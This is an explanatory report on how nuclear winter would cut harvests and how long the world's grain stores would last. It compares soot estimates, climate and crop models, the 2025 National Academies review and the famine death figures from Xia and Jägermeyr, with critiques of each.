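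These objections mean that the published survivor numbers are too high, as Cropper and Harwell had said themselves. They apply most strongly to the countries that weapons would hit, and less to India or Nigeria, where few or no bombs would fall but stores were small anyway. The lack of mills and transport matters especially for the United States and Canada, whose long durations in the table depend on moving grain from rural silos to survivors elsewhere.

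William Graham, the president's science adviser, was more reserved in his covering letter. He wrote that the panel had found the method sound but had not checked the data used in the models, which had since been acknowledged as faulty and modified. He added that this was not an endorsement of the conclusions. The letter does not explain which data were wrong or in which direction, so readers cannot use it to correct the country figures.

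### What makes stores last longer

The calculations above already assume that animals get no grain and that people eat a plain diet. Current food use gives a baseline for how much time these changes add. For their simulations of nuclear winter, Rivers and colleagues estimated the world's stores at the beginning of May by adjusting each country's official year-end stocks of grain, oilseeds, sugar and vegetable oil to that date. They assumed a four-month harvest and even consumption through the year. The total was about 6,000 trillion kcal, enough to feed the 2020 population of 7.7 billion for about twelve months at 2,100 kcal a day, before any allowance for waste.

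The estimate of a year's food in May is longer than the earlier range of three to six months almost entirely because the two count consumption differently. Rivers and colleagues put the world's supply of edible crops and other basic foods at about 5,600 kcal per person per day. Animals eat about 2,000 of this and biofuels use about 800, which leaves 2,800 for people, who waste about a quarter of it. The table divides the same May store by successively smaller rates of use, assuming no new harvests.

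| How people use the store | Drawn from stores per person per day | How long the store lasts |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 5,600 kcal | 4.6 months |
| No biofuel | 4,800 kcal | 5.3 months |
| No biofuel or animal feed | 2,800 kcal | 9.1 months |
| The same, with 2,100 kcal eaten and about 8 per cent wasted | 2,280 kcal | 11.2 months |

Diverting animal feed to people and ending the use of crops for biofuel would together double the time, a far larger gain than any other measure offers. In one year, animals eat almost as many calories of edible crops as the whole store contained in May. Not all of the store is usable, however. Rivers and colleagues set aside two months' supply as working stocks, though they think this is probably too cautious. That would reduce the last figure in the table to a little over nine months.

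Stored food lasts twice as long only if biofuel production and the feeding of edible crops to animals stop immediately. Rivers and colleagues assume that, without government intervention, rising prices would end biofuel production after six months and animal feeding after twelve. Those delays may be reasonable when part of the harvest survives, but after a total loss in May, stored food would run out before either date. In each month of delay, these two uses consume as much stored food as people eat.

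Farmers could not stop feeding their livestock all at once. Rivers and colleagues assume that slaughterhouses could work only about 10 per cent faster, so much of the reduction in feed would have to come from halting breeding. The meat would also need drying, salting or canning to keep for the worst years. Feeding crops to the remaining animals would lose most of the calories, since it takes about 6 kcal of feed to produce 1 kcal of milk or eggs and more than 30 to produce 1 kcal of American beef. Dairy cows make much better use of grass and straw, which people can't eat, than beef cattle do. A kilogram of such feed yields about 400 kcal as milk but 22 kcal as beef, so in the model farmers keep dairy cows and run down the herds that depend on grain.

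Slaughtering livestock adds a one-off supply of food that varies greatly by country. Cropper and Harwell calculated how long a national herd would supply 500 kcal of beef per person a day, a quarter of the daily ration they assumed. If people ate nothing but beef, the herd would last a quarter as long, or about 82 days in the United States, 50 in India and 10 in China. Argentina, which had twice as many cattle as people, could have lived on them for almost a year. These figures count only cattle, so including pigs and poultry would raise the totals, particularly in China.

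Lower waste would make the store last about a quarter longer. Worldwide, people and firms waste 24 to 29 per cent of food after harvest, depending on the crop, and Rivers and colleagues expect this to fall to 6 to 10 per cent if prices triple. They assume that every doubling of the price cuts waste in shops and homes by 64 per cent, while losses in storage and transport stay the same. That relationship comes from ordinary times, and nobody has observed whether it holds at prices this high. Such prices would also make food unaffordable for many people.

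Cutting rations is the simplest way to make stored food last longer. After a total loss of harvests, the time stocks last is inversely proportional to the ration, so a twelve-month supply at 2,100 kcal per person a day lasts almost seventeen months at 1,500. Cropper and Harwell thought that anyone eating well below 2,000 kcal would need another source of food to survive for long. A ration of 1,500 kcal can therefore sustain a population for some months until a harvest or a new source of food arrives, but not indefinitely.

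Rivers and colleagues also combined these measures in their simulated nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot and no food trade. Cutting waste and ending feed and biofuel use after the assumed delays raised the share of the world's caloric needs met in the worst month from 15 to 29 per cent. Saving stored food and meat for the coldest years raised it to 37 per cent, and giving people priority over animals and biofuels from the start raised it to the 51 per cent already mentioned. The gain from saving food depends on countries using up their stocks. If they kept back the reserve they normally carry over between harvests, the share fell from 37 to 28 per cent.

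## How a nuclear war could block sunlight

How quickly stored food would run out in a nuclear winter depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere and how long it stays there. The stratosphere is the dry, stable layer above the weather, which begins about 7 km up at the poles and about 18 km up at the equator. Rain washes soot out of the air below it within days or weeks, but almost no rain falls in the stratosphere, so soot there can dim sunlight worldwide for years.

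The soot would come from burning cities. The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite paper, fabric and wood kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment. The explosion also throws up dust and debris, but with weapons of a megaton or less the fires would probably produce far more. Where enough burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from all sides. The Hamburg firestorm of July 1943 sent smoke 9 to 12 km up.

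### From TTAPS to modern climate models

Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention in 1982 to the smoke that a nuclear war would produce. A year later, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated its effect on the climate in a paper known by their initials, TTAPS. In their baseline war, fires in cities and fuel depots burned 4,950 Tg of fuel and gave off 145 Tg of smoke, including about 46 Tg of soot. Only about 3.5 Tg of that soot reached the stratosphere, but the smoke lower down was also thick enough to affect the climate. In many of the wars they simulated, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C.

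Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. Three-dimensional models gave less cooling, and in 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the effects would be much milder, an outcome nicknamed "nuclear autumn". The name understates the danger, because a few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a harvest.

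Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986) explained in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* that flaming fires produce smoke rich in elemental carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly. In *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, Turco (1986) reviewed studies since late 1984 that looked beyond blast, heat and local fallout to worldwide effects. Interest in the subject then faded with the end of the Cold War.

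Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues ran modern climate models that extended high into the stratosphere. In these simulations, sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air and rises with it, a process called self-lofting. The cooling therefore lasted for years, whereas the 1980s models had mostly shown it lasting months. A simulated war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, put 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) of soot into the upper atmosphere and cooled the world by about 1.25°C. A simulated war between the United States and Russia put up 150 million tonnes and cooled the world by 7 to 8°C, more than it cooled in the last ice age.

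### Soot as a product

The most thorough recent review of this chain is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered from the country's main scientific advisory body. Its committee adapted a formula that Wolfgang Seiler and Crutzen had devised for forest fires, in which emissions are the burned area times the fuel on it, the share that burns and the soot per kilogram burned. Counting only the soot that reaches the stratosphere takes three more factors:

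$$M = N \cdot A \cdot F \cdot c \cdot e \cdot (1 - r) \cdot \ell$$

Here $N$ is the number of weapons that set cities on fire, $A$ the area each one burns, $F$ the fuel per unit of area, $c$ the share of the fuel that burns and $e$ the soot per unit of fuel burned. Rain removes a share $r$ of the soot as it rises, and a share $\ell$ of the rest reaches the stratosphere, either in the plume or by self-lofting.

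If 100 weapons each set fire to 11.65 km², the area of the Hiroshima firestorm, in cities with as much fuel as Hamburg had (156 kg per square metre), each weapon ignites 1.82 million tonnes of fuel. A firestorm burns nearly all of it. At 20 g of soot per kilogram of fuel, the value Toon and colleagues used in 2019, each fire emits about 36,000 tonnes of soot. If rain removes a fifth of the soot, as Toon and colleagues assumed in 2007, and the rest reaches the stratosphere, the 100 fires put 2.9 million tonnes (2.9 Tg) there.

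Lower values from the same literature give a very different answer for the same 100 weapons.

| Factor | Higher value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned per weapon | 11.65 km² (Hiroshima) | 11.65 km² (Hiroshima) |
| Fuel per square metre | 156 kg (Hamburg, 1943) | 17.5 kg (middle of the range for US cities) |
| Share of fuel burned | 100% (firestorm) | 50% |
| Soot per kg of fuel | 20 g (Toon and colleagues) | 7.7 g (burning buildings) |
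| Share reaching the stratosphere | 80% | 28% (Australian wildfires) |
| **Soot in the stratosphere** | **2.9 Tg** | **0.02 Tg** |

The totals differ by a factor of about 130, although none of the values is extreme. Fuel accounts for a factor of nine, more than any other row. The table probably understates fuel's importance, because smoke from a fire with little fuel also rises less, so rain removes more of it.

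The figures from Robock, Toon and colleagues lie above the higher column. Five teragrams of soot from 100 weapons is 50,000 tonnes per weapon. If each kilogram of fuel produces 20 g of soot and rain removes a fifth of it, each weapon must burn about 3.1 million tonnes of fuel, or nearly 270 kg per square metre over an area the size of Hiroshima's fire. Toon and colleagues reached such loads by assuming 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant and weapons aimed at the most crowded districts. At that rate, 3.1 million tonnes corresponds to about 280,000 people, or 24,000 per square kilometre, a density found in parts of the largest South Asian cities.

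The simulated war between the United States and Russia produces 150 Tg of soot from 4,400 weapons, or about 34,000 tonnes per weapon. That is less per weapon than in the smaller war, even though each 100-kiloton weapon burns several times as much area. Thousands of weapons cannot all hit the world's most crowded districts, so most burn places with much less fuel.

### What the National Academies found at each step

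The committee published its findings in June 2025. It reviewed existing research and ran no models of its own. It did not assign probabilities to its scenarios or cover radioactive fallout.

The first difference between the National Academies report and the earlier studies is their choice of targets. The committee expected armies to aim mainly at missile silos, bases and command centres, most of which lie outside cities, and thought a country would probably use about half its stockpile. Its regional war uses 150 weapons, 20 of them in or near cities, whereas Robock, Toon and colleagues assumed 100 weapons, all hitting cities. If the 20 urban fires each produced 50,000 tonnes of soot, the total would be 1 Tg. In the committee's largest war, 400 of 2,000 warheads explode in or near cities. Its middle scenario, a war between the United States and China, has the largest urban share, at 180 of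 400 warheads. The committee warned that the real numbers could be less than half or more than twice its estimates. World stockpiles have also shrunk, from about 65,000 weapons in 1985 to about 12,500 in 2023.

A bomb on a city does not always cause a firestorm. Studies of the Second World War fires suggest that a firestorm needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at the same time, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 km². The fire in Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of the one in Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city from the flash and there was less to burn. Most climate studies assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, which the National Academies called unlikely. A moving fire front, or conflagration, forms more easily than a firestorm and can also send smoke high enough for self-lofting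 to begin.

Nobody has good figures for how much fuel cities contain. Estimates for American cities average 14 to 21 kg per square metre, below the firestorm threshold, but estimates for city centres range from 100 to more than 600. In Washington, DC, fuel per person varies between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes depending on land use, while Toon and colleagues applied a single figure of 11 tonnes. In districts built mostly of concrete, collapsing walls could bury much of the fuel before it burned. Fire-resistant construction has also changed since the 1940s, and buildings now contain far more plastic.

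The amount of soot released per kilogram of fuel is also uncertain. Burning forests give off about 0.5 g, buildings about 7.7 g and crude oil 39 to 53 g. Toon and colleagues use 20 g, an average over the fuels and conditions they expect in an attack, which is 2.6 times the figure for buildings. The National Academies noted this gap but did not say which value is right. Most measurements for buildings come from experiments in enclosed spaces, which may not represent a burning city well.

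As water vapour condenses in the smoke plume, it releases heat, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps argued in 2022 that firestorm plumes cannot reach the stratosphere without this heat. But condensed water also falls as rain and takes soot with it. Fresh soot repels water, but it becomes easier to wash out over the next day or so as other substances coat it. No one has measured how much soot rain removes from the plume of a nuclear fire, and the National Academies listed this among the major unknowns.

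Wildfires offer the best evidence for self-lofting. In early 2020, smoke from the Australian bushfires rose from 14 to 30 km in about two months. The National Academies estimated that about 28 per cent (±27 percentage points) of the smoke from those fires reached the stratosphere. Simulations matched the observed rise when soot made up about 2.5 per cent of the smoke and organic carbon the rest. Some nuclear war simulations use pure soot, which would rise faster and stay up longer. Smoke from buildings contains much more soot than smoke from forests, so the soot share for burning cities probably lies between these two values.

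Estimates of how long the soot stays in the atmosphere also differ. In a climate model that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used, 5 Tg of soot falls to about 37 per cent of its initial amount in two to three years. In the model behind most of the recent Rutgers and Colorado work, this takes about eight years. If it took two and a half years, 14 per cent of the soot would remain after five years, compared with 54 per cent if it took eight. If crop losses were proportional to soot, the longer-lasting soot would require about three times as much stored food. Jägermeyr and colleagues found that crops would suffer for 10 to 15 years in a nuclear winter with long-lasting soot.

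Physicists understand the effect on sunlight much better. The National Academies found that climate models agree closely for soot loads up to about 5 Tg. Each teragram reduces the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre, averaged over the world in the second year after the war. Five teragrams would therefore block about 13.5 watts per square metre, or 7 per cent of the roughly 184 that normally arrive. At larger loads, each added teragram blocks less than the one before, because less light is left to block. If the reduction stayed at 2.7 watts per teragram, 150 Tg would block more than twice the sunlight that normally reaches the ground, which is impossible.

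Land then cools quickly and the oceans cool slowly. Less water evaporates from a cooler, darker surface, so rainfall begins to drop within about two weeks. In the simulation that Jägermeyr and colleagues used, 5 Tg of soot cools the world by 1.8°C and cuts rainfall by 8 per cent for at least five years. The hot soot would also destroy ozone and let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, though estimates of this effect from simulations with pure soot may be too high or too low.

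The National Academies considered knowledge of the climate system fairly robust, and knowledge of war plans, fires and human behaviour much weaker. They recommended that several modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists have done for global warming for decades. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they also urged researchers at the study's launch to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

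### Rutgers and Colorado, Los Alamos and Livermore

Because the evidence on fires is weak, three groups of competent scientists can simulate much the same war and disagree about whether it would change the climate. Jon Reisner of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspected that earlier work had skipped a step. Reisner (2015) argued that the effect on the climate depends mainly on the fraction of soot that reaches the stratosphere, and that this fraction should come from a simulation of the fire itself.

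In 2018 Reisner and colleagues simulated the war between India and Pakistan from the fireball onwards. Their 100 fires produced up to 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg used by Robock, Toon and colleagues, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain soon removed it, and they found no nuclear winter. When they put 5 Tg straight into the upper troposphere, the layer just below the stratosphere, their climate model cooled the world about as much as Robock's had. The two groups therefore largely agree on how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about how much of it the fires would send there.

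The soot totals are similar, but the amounts of fuel are very different. As a worst case, Reisner and colleagues assumed that all the carbon in the fuel turned into soot. The National Academies treated this as equal to 1,000 g of soot per kilogram of fuel, fifty times the value that Toon and colleagues used. The fires that Reisner and colleagues modelled therefore consumed only about 37,000 tonnes of fuel each, while Toon and colleagues' figures require about 3 million. The effect on the climate would have been too small to detect if Reisner and colleagues had used measured soot values with the same amount of fuel. Burning eighty times as much fuel would have produced a very different plume.

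Robock, Toon and colleagues disputed this point in a comment published in 2019. They argued that the simulated district resembled a suburb of Atlanta and had far less to burn than the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities. They also noted that the simulation covered less than an hour, whereas Hamburg's fire peaked two to three hours after the bombing, and criticised the lack of access to the data and code that other researchers would need to repeat the calculation.

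Reisner and colleagues responded with new simulations with more fuel. The most extreme, at about 726 kg per square metre, produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but still put too little soot into the stratosphere for a nuclear winter. This strengthens their case, because the result does not depend only on the suburb simulation. It still depends on how well one model represents a kind of fire that nobody has measured from the inside, and the photographs and reports of 1943 and 1945 are too rough to test the model.

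At Livermore, another weapons laboratory, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues (2020) varied the fuel load in simulations. With 10 kg burned per square metre, smoke rose only 2 to 4 km, rain removed it and the global climate did not change. With 160 kg, about what Hamburg had, and 100 such fires burning at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. The height of the plume also depended strongly on moisture and wind.

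Livermore's work suggests that both other groups could be right about the cities they had in mind, so it matters which case real cities resemble. A survey of combustible material in 35 residential buildings in Kanpur, in northern India, found an average of 30 kg per square metre of floor. If such buildings had four storeys and covered 40 per cent of the ground, a district would hold 48 kg per square metre of land, just over the firestorm threshold but less than a third of Hamburg's load. Taller buildings, shops and warehouses would raise the figure, and concrete rubble would lower the share that burned. This rough estimate makes 5 Tg of soot from 100 small weapons look high, although it does not rule out a teragram or so. A war with thousands of larger weapons leaves more room for error, because even much less soot per weapon would add up to many teragrams.

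### Where the question stands in late 2026

In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted to create a 21-member Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War and asked it to report in 2027. Its remit includes public health, farming and economies as well as climate. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, published a collection of papers in November. The collection, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), describes the panel as updating the scientific assessment. The papers grew out of a June workshop in Stockholm that brought together natural scientists, lawyers, political scientists and officials and paid particular attention to the Nordic countries. The editors want the panel's findings to reach the people who make nuclear policy, which did not happen automatically in the 1980s.

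Toon assessed the state of the field in the Drell Lecture at Stanford University on 13 October 2026. The lecture announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), lists the same uncertain steps that the National Academies examined, from likely targets to the response of crops, and Toon names measurements that could reduce the uncertainty in three of them. Satellites can now map the type and volume of buildings worldwide, which would improve estimates of fuel. Aircraft have sampled wildfire smoke, which would improve estimates of lofting. Measurements of smoke from burning buildings could settle its composition, but Toon says none exist yet, a harsher judgement of the experimental data than the National Academies committee's. According to Toon, no US federal agency has set up a research programme to do this work in the past forty years.

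## How many people the nuclear famine studies say would starve

Crop scientists who study nuclear winter assume an amount of soot rather than estimating how much a war would produce. They use a climate model to work out how cold, dark and dry farmland would become, then put the result into a model of crop growth. Most of the figures in circulation come from two such studies. Jägermeyr and colleagues traced the effects of a small war on harvests, reserves and trade, but did not estimate deaths. In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University, working with Robock, Toon and others, estimated deaths for wars of six sizes. Their estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia is the best-known number in the field.

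### A small war followed through harvests and trade

Jägermeyr and colleagues started from the 5 Tg war between India and Pakistan. They ran two versions of a climate model three times each to get the changes in temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They then applied these changes to the real daily weather of 1981 to 2009, so each year after the war has 29 versions, some based on good growing weather and some on bad. Six crop models simulated maize, wheat, rice and soybeans in every version, assuming today's fields, growing seasons and fertiliser.

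Losses over the first five years average 10.8 per cent but vary by crop and region. Soybeans lose about 17 per cent, maize 13, wheat 11 and rice only 3, because most rice grows within 30 degrees of the equator, where the cooling is mildest. Maize harvests fall by 17.5 per cent in the United States and Canada, 48 per cent in Russia and 6 per cent in China and East Asia.

The researchers changed one feature of the climate at a time to measure its effect on the maize harvest. Cooling alone cut the harvest by 5.0 per cent, weaker sunlight by 3.7 and lower rainfall by 2.5. All the changes together cut it by 12.1 per cent. Cold slows a plant's development, and in northern fields the maize no longer ripens before the season ends.

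The six models agree well about maize and soybeans, but their estimates of the wheat loss in the worst year range from 3 to 30 per cent. This is partly because they differ in how they handle winter wheat's need for a cold spell before it flowers. The average maize loss in the fourth year is 14 per cent, but it reaches 25 per cent with the weather of 1992, a very good year for farmers. These totals exclude India and Pakistan because the method could not account for fallout and ruined infrastructure there. If both countries lost their whole staple harvest, the world's loss would rise from 11 to 19 per cent.

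The researchers then put the maize and wheat losses into a model of trade among 153 countries. A country with a poor harvest first draws on its reserves and adjusts its trade, and only then cuts what it uses at home. At the start, reserves equal 20 per cent of the world's yearly use of the two grains, or 2.4 months. After one year they are down to 11 per cent, but use has dropped by only 1.2 per cent. By then most of the big exporters have nearly emptied their maize reserves, and their wheat reserves follow a year later. By the fourth year 132 of the 153 countries have run out, and the world uses 13 per cent less maize and wheat than before the war. (The abstract puts this fall in the fifth year, but in the body of the paper it comes in the fourth, and recovery begins in the fifth.)

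Countries that must cut their grain use by more than 10 per cent are home to 200 million people in the first year and 3.9 billion in the fourth. In 45 countries, with 600 million people in total, the cut exceeds 30 per cent. Poor countries that import grain suffer most, even where the cooling is slight. Somalia loses 92 per cent of its wheat, Rwanda 75 per cent and Libya 69 per cent. American harvests fall by 18 per cent, but the United States cuts its own use by less than 3 per cent because it keeps grain it would have exported.

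These percentages cover all uses of maize and wheat in a country, including animal feed, so they are not the share of people who would starve. Much of Canada's 48 per cent loss of maize, for example, would probably fall on livestock. The model also handles each grain separately, so people in it cannot replace wheat with rice. Its reserve figures date from 2006 to 2008, when stocks were low. On USDA's 2026 figures, reserves of wheat and coarse grains equal 24 per cent of yearly use, which would delay the shortages by four or five months if China shared the half it holds. However, countries in the model keep exporting until their reserves are empty, and Jägermeyr and colleagues think real governments might stop sooner.

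### A count of the hungry after six wars

Xia's team made a simpler assumption about trade, that every country stops exporting food, and estimated how many people each country could feed from its own production. The six wars in the study produce between 5 and 150 Tg of soot. The team used a climate model to simulate the weather, one crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a fishery model for the catch at sea. For all other crops, it applied the average loss of those four in the same country. It scaled meat, milk and egg production to the feed and pasture available.

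Air over the world's cropland cools by up to 1.5°C in the smallest war (5 Tg of soot) and 14.8°C in the largest (150 Tg). Crop calories fall by 7 per cent over the first five years with 5 Tg, by up to 50 per cent with 47 Tg, and by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. The fish catch falls less, but wild sea fish provide only 0.5 per cent of the world's food calories today, so they can't make up for the lost crops.

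The team modeled three ways of treating livestock. In the first, farmers keep feeding animals as they do now. In the second, people eat half of the edible feed and animals eat the other half. In the third, farmers give up livestock after the first year, people eat half of the feed, and fishing fleets work harder. The third option yields less food than the second because the other half of the feed goes unused.

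The table gives results for the second calendar year after a war on 15 May. The last column shows how many people would get no food if each country gave 1,911 kcal a day to as many people as it could, with half of livestock feed going to people. The calculation uses the 2010 population of the countries in the study, 6.7 billion.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly (millions) | World food supply in year 2, animals fed as now | World food supply in year 2, people eat half the feed | People without food at end of year 2 (millions) |
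|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | −8% | +14% | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | −24% | −6% | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | −33% | −17% | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | −42% | −28% | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | −49% | −37% | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | −81% | −77% | 5,341 |

The number of people at risk of starving is between 9 and 18 times the number killed by the explosions. Some people are counted in both groups, because the study did not subtract the dead from the population that needs food. In the largest war, nearly everyone killed is counted twice, since most of the bombs fall on countries that could feed almost nobody afterwards.

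With 150 Tg of soot, the food supply falls by about 99 per cent in the United States, Russia and China and by 65 per cent in India. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Australia does much better, but that result is fragile. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of its calories, and the crop model includes only spring wheat, which gains from the cooling there or loses little. The model also uses spring wheat to represent winter wheat everywhere else, although winter wheat lost about twice as much as spring wheat in Jägermeyr and colleagues' simulations.

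The results come from one climate model, run once for each war above 5 Tg, and one crop model. The crop model does not seem pessimistic, since it gives a smaller loss for the 5 Tg war than the average of six other crop models.

### Trade, feed and waste

Even without a war, an end to food trade in 2010 would have left about 5 per cent of people, or 350 million, without enough to eat. That is more than the 255 million in the table for the smallest war (5 Tg), because in that estimate people also eat half of the animal feed. The famine after a 5 Tg war is therefore almost entirely a result of closed borders. With open borders and the same change of diet, the world would have 14 per cent more food than in 2010.

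*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses Xia's results to adjust its estimates of skin cancer deaths for the people who would already have starved. The adjustment made little difference for a 5 Tg war because, according to the paper, so small a shock would have a limited effect on how many people many regions could feed.

Xia's team also calculated how much food each person would get if the whole world shared it equally. In 2010 people ate an average of about 2,310 kcal a day, excluding household waste. Applying the losses above to that figure gives the daily ration per person in the second year.

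| Soot (Tg) | Animals fed and food wasted as now | No household waste | No household waste, and people eat half the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,120 kcal | 2,650 kcal | 3,280 kcal |
| 16 | 1,760 kcal | 2,200 kcal | 2,720 kcal |
| 27 | 1,540 kcal | 1,920 kcal | 2,390 kcal |
| 37 | 1,340 kcal | 1,670 kcal | 2,080 kcal |
| 47 | 1,170 kcal | 1,470 kcal | 1,830 kcal |
| 150 | 430 kcal | 540 kcal | 660 kcal |

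With 27 Tg of soot, people could just reach the threshold of 1,911 kcal a day by ending household waste. With 47 Tg, eating half of the animal feed would leave them slightly short, but Xia's team found that eating all of it would be enough for everyone. So the claim that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people (the 37 and 47 Tg cases) depends on borders being closed to food trade and on how much feed still goes to animals. With 150 Tg, the best ration would be about a third of what people need, and most of the world would go unfed however the harvest was divided.

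Equal sharing is a very optimistic assumption. Xia's team noted that between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world grew more than enough food for everyone. The true figure would lie between the two extremes. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) is a review written for the United Nations panel on nuclear war. It contrasts Xia's result, which assumes no trade and little adaptation, with models in which continued trade and the quick arrival of new foods could prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. Jehn found no research on what would make either outcome more likely.

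*Famine deaths due to the climatic effects of nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates 392 million famine deaths for wars with at least 1,070 detonations. The post takes its death rates from Xia's no-trade results, so its estimate is probably lower than 5.3 billion mostly because it assumes smaller wars and less soot. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had put a 45 per cent chance on more than 4 billion deaths. The author thought this too pessimistic, but acknowledged that they might have been counting other causes of death, such as biological weapons.

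### Whether stored food would run out in a year

Xia's study has drawn its sharpest criticism for assuming that people eat all stored food in the first year, and for counting only the food produced in the second. If the war came in December, some stores would remain in the second year, but the team thinks this would only delay the same shortage by a year, since harvests would stay poor for more than five years.

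A critic on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected in October 2022 that the United States has more than 400 million tonnes of dried grain in store after the autumn harvest. At 3,000 to 4,000 kcal per kilogram, that would feed 330 million people 2,000 kcal a day for 5.0 to 6.6 years. Even in September, just before the main harvest, the remaining 90 million tonnes would last 13 to 18 months.

The arithmetic is right, and it broadly agrees with the American figures that Richards and Cropper and Harwell calculated. The assumption that stores are empty after one year is far wrong for Americans, at least if they stop feeding grain to animals. The critic also accused the researchers of lying, which is unfair because, as one reader replied, the paper states the assumption openly. It also says that rationing could carry some food into the second year.

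Other readers asked how the grain would reach people. American grain moves mostly by rail, through yards and terminals in or near large cities, which are likely targets. A war could destroy the wagons and unloading equipment and kill many of the people who know how to run them. The critic answered that steel rails are hard to destroy and easy to replace from little-used lines, and that most Americans and most American farms are within a hundred kilometres of the Mississippi or the coasts. The reply was that barges are few and the largest river ports are also in cities. Another reader suggested treating Xia's result as what would happen if transport failed, however much grain was in the silos. That is a useful way to read the American figure, although Xia's team did not model transport.

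The bigger difficulty is that Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's people. The United States and Canada together had about 340 million inhabitants in 2010, so feeding all of them from stores would reduce the 5.3 billion by about 6 per cent. China matters much more. If USDA's estimates are right, China's stored wheat and coarse grain would feed its people for about eleven months at 2,100 kcal a day, not counting rice or any new harvest. The rest of the world has much smaller stores, so the assumption of one year looks generous there, if anything. A researcher at ALLFED replied to the critic that the world would have enough food only if trade continued and new foods were produced on a very large scale. The critic then added a correction to the post conceding that both conditions were uncertain.

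The ration table can be used to estimate roughly how long the world's food stores would last. Rivers and colleagues' estimate of stores in May comes to about 780,000 kcal per person. With 47 Tg of soot, and with animals fed and food wasted as now, each person would need about 740 kcal a day more than harvests provide to reach 1,911 kcal. At the present rate of waste, supplying that would take about 920 kcal a day from the stores, so they would last 2.3 years.

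| Soot (Tg) | How long May stores would cover the gap, if the world shared them equally |
|---|---|
| 16 | 11 years |
| 27 | 4.6 years |
| 37 | 3.0 years |
| 47 | 2.3 years |
| 150 | 1.2 years |

This assumes that every year is as bad as the second and that people can use working stocks, so the real times would be shorter. Still, if countries share, Xia's assumption is about right for the largest war and much too pessimistic for the others. Jägermeyr and colleagues' trade model supports this for the smallest war, since more than half of the reserves remain after the first year, even without rationing.

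A nuclear winter that depressed harvests for around a decade would outlast almost any store. Americans could run short in the sixth year if it began in December, when silos were full, and in the second year if it began in September. Counting stores properly would therefore greatly change the number of people without food after two years in a few countries, but would change the number after ten years much less. Stores would also give survivors time to plant something else, which Xia's method leaves out.

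### What farmers could change, and what could go wrong for them

The same critic had attacked that omission in an earlier post, *That one apocalyptic nuclear famine paper is bunk*, objecting that the researchers had assumed a cooling of 10°C in the northern hemisphere and then had farmers plant the same crops in the same fields. The critic was mistaken about the cooling, which is a result of the climate model, but the objection about crops and fields is fair. Xia's model adjusts sowing dates to temperature but keeps the location of cropland and the choice of crops fixed, and the team listed both among the topics for future work. The critic expected people to clear the Amazon, farm more land in the tropics and switch to hardier crops.

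Readers of the post replied that studies of global warming commonly make the same simplification, which overstates the damage from warming or cooling. They added that farmers who wanted to switch would need seed, spare parts and knowledge just when their usual suppliers had disappeared.

*Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, a 2025 study led by Yuning Shi and Armen Kemanian at Pennsylvania State University, simulated maize production under the same range of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. It used a model called Cycles, which tracks carbon and nitrogen through soil, plants and air. The simulation covered 38,572 locations, according to Mulhollem's *Simulating the unthinkable*, the university's account of the work. Without adaptation, yearly maize production falls by 7 per cent in the smallest war and 80 per cent in the largest, and takes 7 to 12 years to recover.

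The team then modelled farmers switching to quicker-maturing maize as the climate cooled and back to slower types as it warmed. This raised production over the recovery period by 10 per cent compared with no adaptation. If the same gain held in the worst year of the largest war, a harvest at 20 per cent of normal would rise only to 22 per cent. The estimate does not include gains from replacing maize with potatoes, barley or other cold-tolerant crops, or from moving crops to warmer places. Jehn cited a 2025 study by Simon Blouin and colleagues which found that moving crops could make up for a substantial part of the losses.

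Even the 10 per cent depends on having the right seed. Countries that have always grown slow-maturing maize hold little quick-maturing seed, and they would all need it at once. The Penn State team proposed "Agricultural Resilience Kits", packages of seed and farming technology suited to each region and climate. Governments would prepare them in advance to cover the years when suppliers could not deliver. The kits would also help after a large volcanic eruption. Shi thought internationally coordinated planning for them was unlikely, but hoped that awareness alone would improve preparation.

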